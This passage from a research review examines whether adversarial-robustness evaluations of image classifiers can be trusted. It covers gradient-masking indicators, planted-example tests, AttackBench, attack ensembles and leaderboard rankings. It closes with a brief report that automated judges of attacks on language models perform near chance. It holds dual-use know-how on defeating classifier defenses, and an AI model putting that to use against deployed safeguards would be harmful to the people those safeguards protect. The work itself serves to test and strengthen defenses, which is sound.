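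None of the indicators fired in either of two evaluations that the researchers considered sound. Both used PGD with 100 steps, one against an undefended network, which had 0% robust accuracy, and the other against an adversarially trained network, which had 48%. Only the second evaluation tests for false alarms, because an attack that fools the network on every image has clearly not failed.

Pintor and colleagues also tried the indicators on malware and audio. None fired on a linear Android malware detector that kept 58% robust accuracy when the attacker could add five objects to an app. One would hope for this result, since a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. Three fired on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. The researchers suggested repairs for that case but did not report how well they worked.

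### How strong is the evidence?

Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven defenses because they were already known to be broken. The results therefore show that the indicators would have caught these mistakes, but not how often they would catch mistakes in a test that nobody has yet questioned. Deep Neural Rejection is the closest to a new finding, but several of the people who re-tested it had also designed it.

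Sampling error on 100 images cannot explain a fall from 95% to 1%, so the small samples are less of a concern. The starting figures are less reliable, because they evidently depend on how the old test is reconstructed. In Pintor's 2021 slides, ensemble diversity starts at 38% and Turning a Weakness into a Strength at 35%, compared with 48% and 77% a year later.

Off-the-shelf APGD is a harder comparison, because the better of its two versions reduced robust accuracy to 3% or less on four of the seven defenses without any diagnosis. The indicators made a large difference on the other three, where noise or a non-differentiable component made both versions fail. They also help a tester who runs only one version. Distillation had a robust accuracy of 99% against APGD with cross-entropy, and Turning a Weakness into a Strength had 68% against APGD with DLR. In both cases the unconstrained attack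 failed on most of the images checked, which would have warned the tester.

False alarms are largely unmeasured, because only sound evaluations that find some robustness could reveal them, and the study has very few of these. The unconstrained attack also failed on six further published models, including some whose robustness is widely accepted. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator fires. They compare their method to software testing, which removes known faults without showing that a program has none.

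In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) questions more generally what an attack's path can reveal. He adversarially trained two versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, one at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2, and recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images per model. At an attack budget of 0.1, the two models had similar average loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracies of 73% and 75%. Their robust accuracies differed widely at a budget of 0.2, at 8% and 68%, but the curves were not drawn at that budget. The study did not test the indicators, which are meant to detect a failed search rather than measure a model's robustness.

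*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel, Carlini and colleagues, 2022), published in the same year as the indicators' conference paper, poses a more serious challenge. It calls the indicators passive, because they look for symptoms of failure, and proposes an active test that plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. For each clean image, the tester samples some points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge. The tester then replaces the defended network's last layer with one trained to separate the two groups perfectly, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Every point at the edge is now an adversarial example for the modified model. If the original attack finds none, it is too weak to support any claim about the original model. A random search with a similar number of tries shows whether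 the task was too easy.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. Their test also works for attacks that don't use gradients, and unlike five of the six indicators, it tries the attack on a case where success is known to be possible. The sixth indicator, the unconstrained attack, does this too, but only at a budget far larger than the one under test. However, the indicators suggest what to repair, whereas after a failed active test the tester still has to find the cause.

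The active test has since helped to break a new defense. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that combines predictions from several noisy, rescaled copies of an image. The original attack passed the planted-example test only 60% of the time, and plots of the loss showed tall spikes caused by the model's randomness. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 62% under AutoAttack and 54% under PGD with 500 steps. The researchers then attacked a copy of the model that took a simple average of its internal predictions, and tested the resulting images on the real defense. Robust accuracy fell to 33%, then to 28% with EoT, and to 11% with more steps and a different loss. Attacking a simplified model can therefore work better than attacking the defense directly, as long as success is measured on the real defense.

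The six indicators detect only errors that make an attack too weak, so they would miss another mistake that Zhang and colleagues made. Their first version reset the budget at each stage of the attack, which allowed changes up to ten times too large and made the defense look weaker than it was. To guard against such errors, they now save the perturbed images and check them with a separate program.

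Few people outside the group seem to use the indicators as a package. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) used them to check its PGD results, but Biggio and Pintor co-wrote it. The underlying checks have spread further. AutoAttack now warns its users about randomness and zero gradients, and Pintor and colleagues say their work inspired this. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked image classifiers for ballots, found that one attack left 16% of images correctly classified even when every pixel could take any value. It concluded that the model was masking its gradients and set out to improve a different attack.

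Designers of new defenses still choose their own checks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on EoT, longer PGD runs, a gradient-free attack, and transfer. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with the measured change in loss over tiny steps and treats their agreement as evidence that the defense does not mask its gradients. That check can expose a false gradient, but an attack that follows a correct gradient can still end up in a region with no adversarial examples.

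## How far can standard attacks and benchmarks be trusted?

In 2022 Pintor and colleagues also tried their indicators on six published CIFAR-10 models, five of them from the leaderboard RobustBench. They attacked each model with two unadapted versions of APGD at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The sixth indicator fired for every model because the attack failed on at least two of the ten images checked, even with no limit on how much it could change them. They called all six evaluations unreliable, which is serious because researchers commonly use RobustBench to compare defenses.

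*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with one perturbation budget per norm. AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD, then FAB, then Square, which needs no gradients. The organizers restrict which models they admit, to keep out defenses that merely make gradients useless, and they flag a result if Square does better than the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues object that the flag can miss flawed tests, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

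### What became of the six models

The table names each model after its lead author. The 2022 figures come from 100 images per model and the 2026 figures from 1,000.

| Model | APGD in 2022, cross-entropy / DLR | Failures of the unlimited attack, out of 10 | AutoAttack in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 90% / 90% | 10 / 10 | 0% |
| Rebuffi | 64% / 65% | 4 / 5 | 61.9% |
| Carmon | 59% / 55% | 4 / 3 | – |
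| Sehwag | 62% / 57% | 4 / 4 | – |
| Wu | 62% / 59% | 4 / 3 | – |
| Ding | 47% / 49% | 2 / 2 | – |

The later measurements come from Scionis and colleagues, whose own attacks gave the same two results as AutoAttack. The Stutz model lost all its apparent robustness, and AutoAttack needed only about 195 queries per image to show this. The 90% figure from 2022 was probably the model's accuracy on clean images, which would mean that APGD had not found a single adversarial example.

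However, the two figures may not measure the same thing. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) train a model to give low-confidence answers on adversarial examples so that it can reject them, and they report its robustness with a confidence threshold in place. Scionis and colleagues allow no rejection and count every wrong label as an error. Pintor and colleagues do not say which rule they used. If they counted rejected images as safe, 90% and 0% could both be right. The alarm would still have been justified, because an unlimited attack could turn an image into an ordinary photograph from another class, which the model would normally accept.

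There is no sign that the 2022 figure for the Rebuffi model was badly wrong. With only 100 images, chance alone can move a result by about nine percentage points either way, so a difference of two or three points means little. The two studies also cite different papers by the same team and may have tested different networks.

Scionis and colleagues did not test the other four, though their pool includes a different Sehwag model. The two versions of APGD disagreed by two to five points on these four, so the weaker version overstated robustness by at least that much. Two of the flagged figures were measured again later, and one collapsed while the other held up. An unlimited attack may go wrong far from the original image, so its failure is weak evidence about how well the attack searched within 8/255. "Unreliable" was too strong for the Rebuffi model, though a closer look was reasonable.

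### Measuring the attacks

Unlike an alarm, *AttackBench* (2024) measures how weak an attack is. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues, including Pintor, Roli and Biggio, took the code from six libraries and from the attacks' inventors, and ran it with default settings on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the model counts the queries and, after the last one, returns the correct label and a gradient of zero so that the attack can't progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example, which fixes the bug of returning the last point instead of the best one. A fixed-budget attack such as APGD has to try several perturbation budgets to find the smallest one that succeeds. The benchmark doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one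 budget that fails and one that succeeds, then searches between them. This search has ten trials, which share the 2,000 queries.

Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with the attack frontier, the robustness curve that results from keeping, for each image, the smallest successful change found by any attack in the pool. They call the score optimality:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and A and A\* are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier up to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds has an area of ρε₀. Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at a budget of 0.1, so ρε₀ is 0.09. If the attack's area is 0.036 and the frontier's is 0.030, optimality is (0.09 − 0.036)/(0.09 − 0.030), or 0.90. The ranking uses each attack's average optimality over all the models for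 a dataset.

FMN came second under ℓ0 on both datasets, but well behind σ-zero, a newer attack designed for that norm. On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98.4% and FMN 85.3%. FMN was fifth under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, with 90.8% against 92.9% for the leader, DDN. Under ℓ∞, it missed the top five on CIFAR-10 but came third on ImageNet. So FMN is still competitive, but it no longer has the clear ℓ0 lead its inventors reported in 2021. APGD did very well even though it was designed for fixed budgets.

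Some of the winning attacks come from the benchmark's own authors. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio co-wrote the paper on σ-zero, and Rony led the work on DDN. The same scoring rule applies to every attack, but the choice of models and the use of default settings could favor some. Default settings suit attacks that need little tuning, and the work on HO-FMN showed that tuning alone can move FMN ahead of APGD under ℓ∞.

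### One attack, several results

The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original code uses one. Because the number of queries is capped, the extra starts can use them all up at one perturbation budget before the attack tries smaller ones. Much of the drop therefore comes from the query cap, and a tester who runs ART's version at a single perturbation budget with no cap might benefit from the restarts.

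The default loss made a similar difference on ImageNet. The original APGD code used cross-entropy and scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the AdvLib version, which defaults to DLR, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. FMN's results also varied between implementations. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, its original code scored 96.4% under ℓ2 and the Foolbox version scored 48.0%.

Because of differences like these, Cinà and colleagues warned in 2025, with the EU's AI Act in mind, about certificates based on flawed tests. They advised against relying on off-the-shelf attack code without checking it, especially where regulation or safety is involved.

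A high optimality score doesn't guarantee that an attack comes close to the true minimum, because the score compares it with a frontier built only from the attacks in the pool. One of the models in *AttackBench* is a k-winners-take-all network, the defense with the very noisy loss. The AdvLib version of APGD scored 95.8% on it under ℓ∞. But in the 2022 experiments, unadapted APGD did much worse on such a network than an attack that averaged out the noise. *AttackBench* ran its attacks with default settings and didn't adapt them to this defense, so the frontier may be far from the true minimum there.

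### Choosing an ensemble of attacks

No attack averaged 100% in *AttackBench*, so a tester can gain by combining several. *Adversarial Frontiers*, which Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026, proposes a way to choose them and raises three objections to ranking defenses by AutoAttack at a single budget.

The main objection is that the ranking of the models depends on the budget. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and others keeps 71.1% robust accuracy and one by Maini and others keeps 58.9%, but at larger budgets the Maini model is ahead. Across the budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2. Some of this movement is unimportant, because models with similar scores can change places over small differences, but the reversal of a 12-point gap shows a real difference between defenses.

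Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case, and that it uses a fixed amount of computation. Testers can't reduce that amount to get a rough answer or increase it to get a better one.

Their alternative draws on a pool of runs from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and a minimum-norm version of APGD. The pool also includes restarts from random points and runs that target a particular wrong class. A greedy procedure decides how many queries each run gets. Every run starts with none, and at each step the procedure gives more queries to whichever run would raise average optimality most per added query. If 200 queries of FMN would add 2 points and 1,000 queries of APGD would add 5, the procedure picks FMN first, because it gains 0.01 points per query and APGD only 0.005. The procedure stops when the query budget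 runs out or more queries would no longer raise average optimality.

The researchers used 17 models to make these choices and kept 13 others for testing. They built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue later. FMN makes up a fifth of the smallest ℓ∞ ensemble. It has a small share under ℓ0 and ℓ1 and is not used under ℓ2.

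According to Scionis and colleagues, the small ensemble can settle some comparisons. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, because more queries can only lower its curve. This saves computation and correctly predicts which model would look better after 12,000 queries each. In their example, they also conclude that the new model is less robust, but the comparison does not prove this, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

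### Ranking defenses without choosing a budget

To rank the defenses, Scionis and colleagues construct a defense frontier. For each image, they keep the largest distance that the ensemble found on any of the models. These distances give the curve of a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under this frontier. A model with an area of 0.030 would have a DOI of 75% against a frontier with an area of 0.040.

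A CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and others has the highest DOI under ℓ∞, at 87.7%, although two other models do slightly better at 8/255. Under ℓ1, the same model scores only 25.5%. A model by Jiang and others, trained against ℓ1 attacks, has the highest ℓ1 score, at 81.9%, but scores only 43.3% under ℓ∞. A leaderboard that covers one norm would not show these differences.

The index depends on which models are in the pool, so adding a more robust model can lower the other models' scores. Scionis and colleagues address this by publishing a fixed reference pool. The index also averages over the whole curve, which hides where a model is weak, so a designer who knows roughly how much an attacker can change should still read the curve at that budget.

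### Are the new ensembles better than AutoAttack?

These results are for the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version for comparison, but the ensembles reached at least 98.1% optimality under ℓ0 on every model.

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve: ensemble at least as strong | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Mean optimality, ensemble / AutoAttack | 98.9% / 97.8% | 99.6% / 97.1% | 99.6% / 99.2% |
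| Standard budget: ensemble at least as strong | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the standard ℓ∞ budget, for which many of these defenses were trained, because it leaves them with lower robust accuracy. It also used fewer queries there, at most about 6,700 per image. But it needs more queries to produce a whole curve of robust accuracy, because it has to run again at every budget.

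For a given model, the optimality formula uses the same clean accuracy, end point and frontier for the ensembles and AutoAttack, so whichever has the smaller area under its curve gets the higher score. The comparison over whole curves is therefore not skewed by the frontier coming from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, although the shared pool does mean that 99.6% doesn't measure closeness to the true minimum. The ensembles do have a different advantage, since the greedy procedure chose them to minimize this area, while AutoAttack's designers had single budgets in mind.

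AutoAttack's curve is a greater difficulty, because Scionis and colleagues ran the attack at only ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. These lines make AutoAttack look weaker than it is where the true curve falls below them, as it does in a long tail, and stronger where the curve rises above them. Under ℓ∞ the ensembles lead by only about a third of a point, which interpolation could explain, and they have no lead at the standard budget, where no interpolation is needed. Under ℓ2 the lead is more than two points and persists at the standard budget, where the ensemble cut one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. The case for replacing AutoAttack is therefore good under ℓ2, fair under ℓ1 and unproven under ℓ∞. Reading the ensembles' curves at the same ten budgets would be a simple way to check whether interpolation explains their lead.

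Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defenses with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts, because every attack in their pool follows gradients. AutoAttack does include a gradient-free attack, Square. Defenses that obstruct gradients first made robustness tests suspect, and a tester evaluating one would still need the indicators, or an adaptive attack, before trusting either curve.

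Anyone can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, but testers of language models often use another model to judge whether a response is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that such judges did little better than chance on responses to attacks, and that human raters found only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses flagged by an automated judge to be harmful. This is the opposite error, since it makes attacks look more successful than they are. However, the raters saw only flagged responses, so they could not count the harmful ones that the judge had missed.
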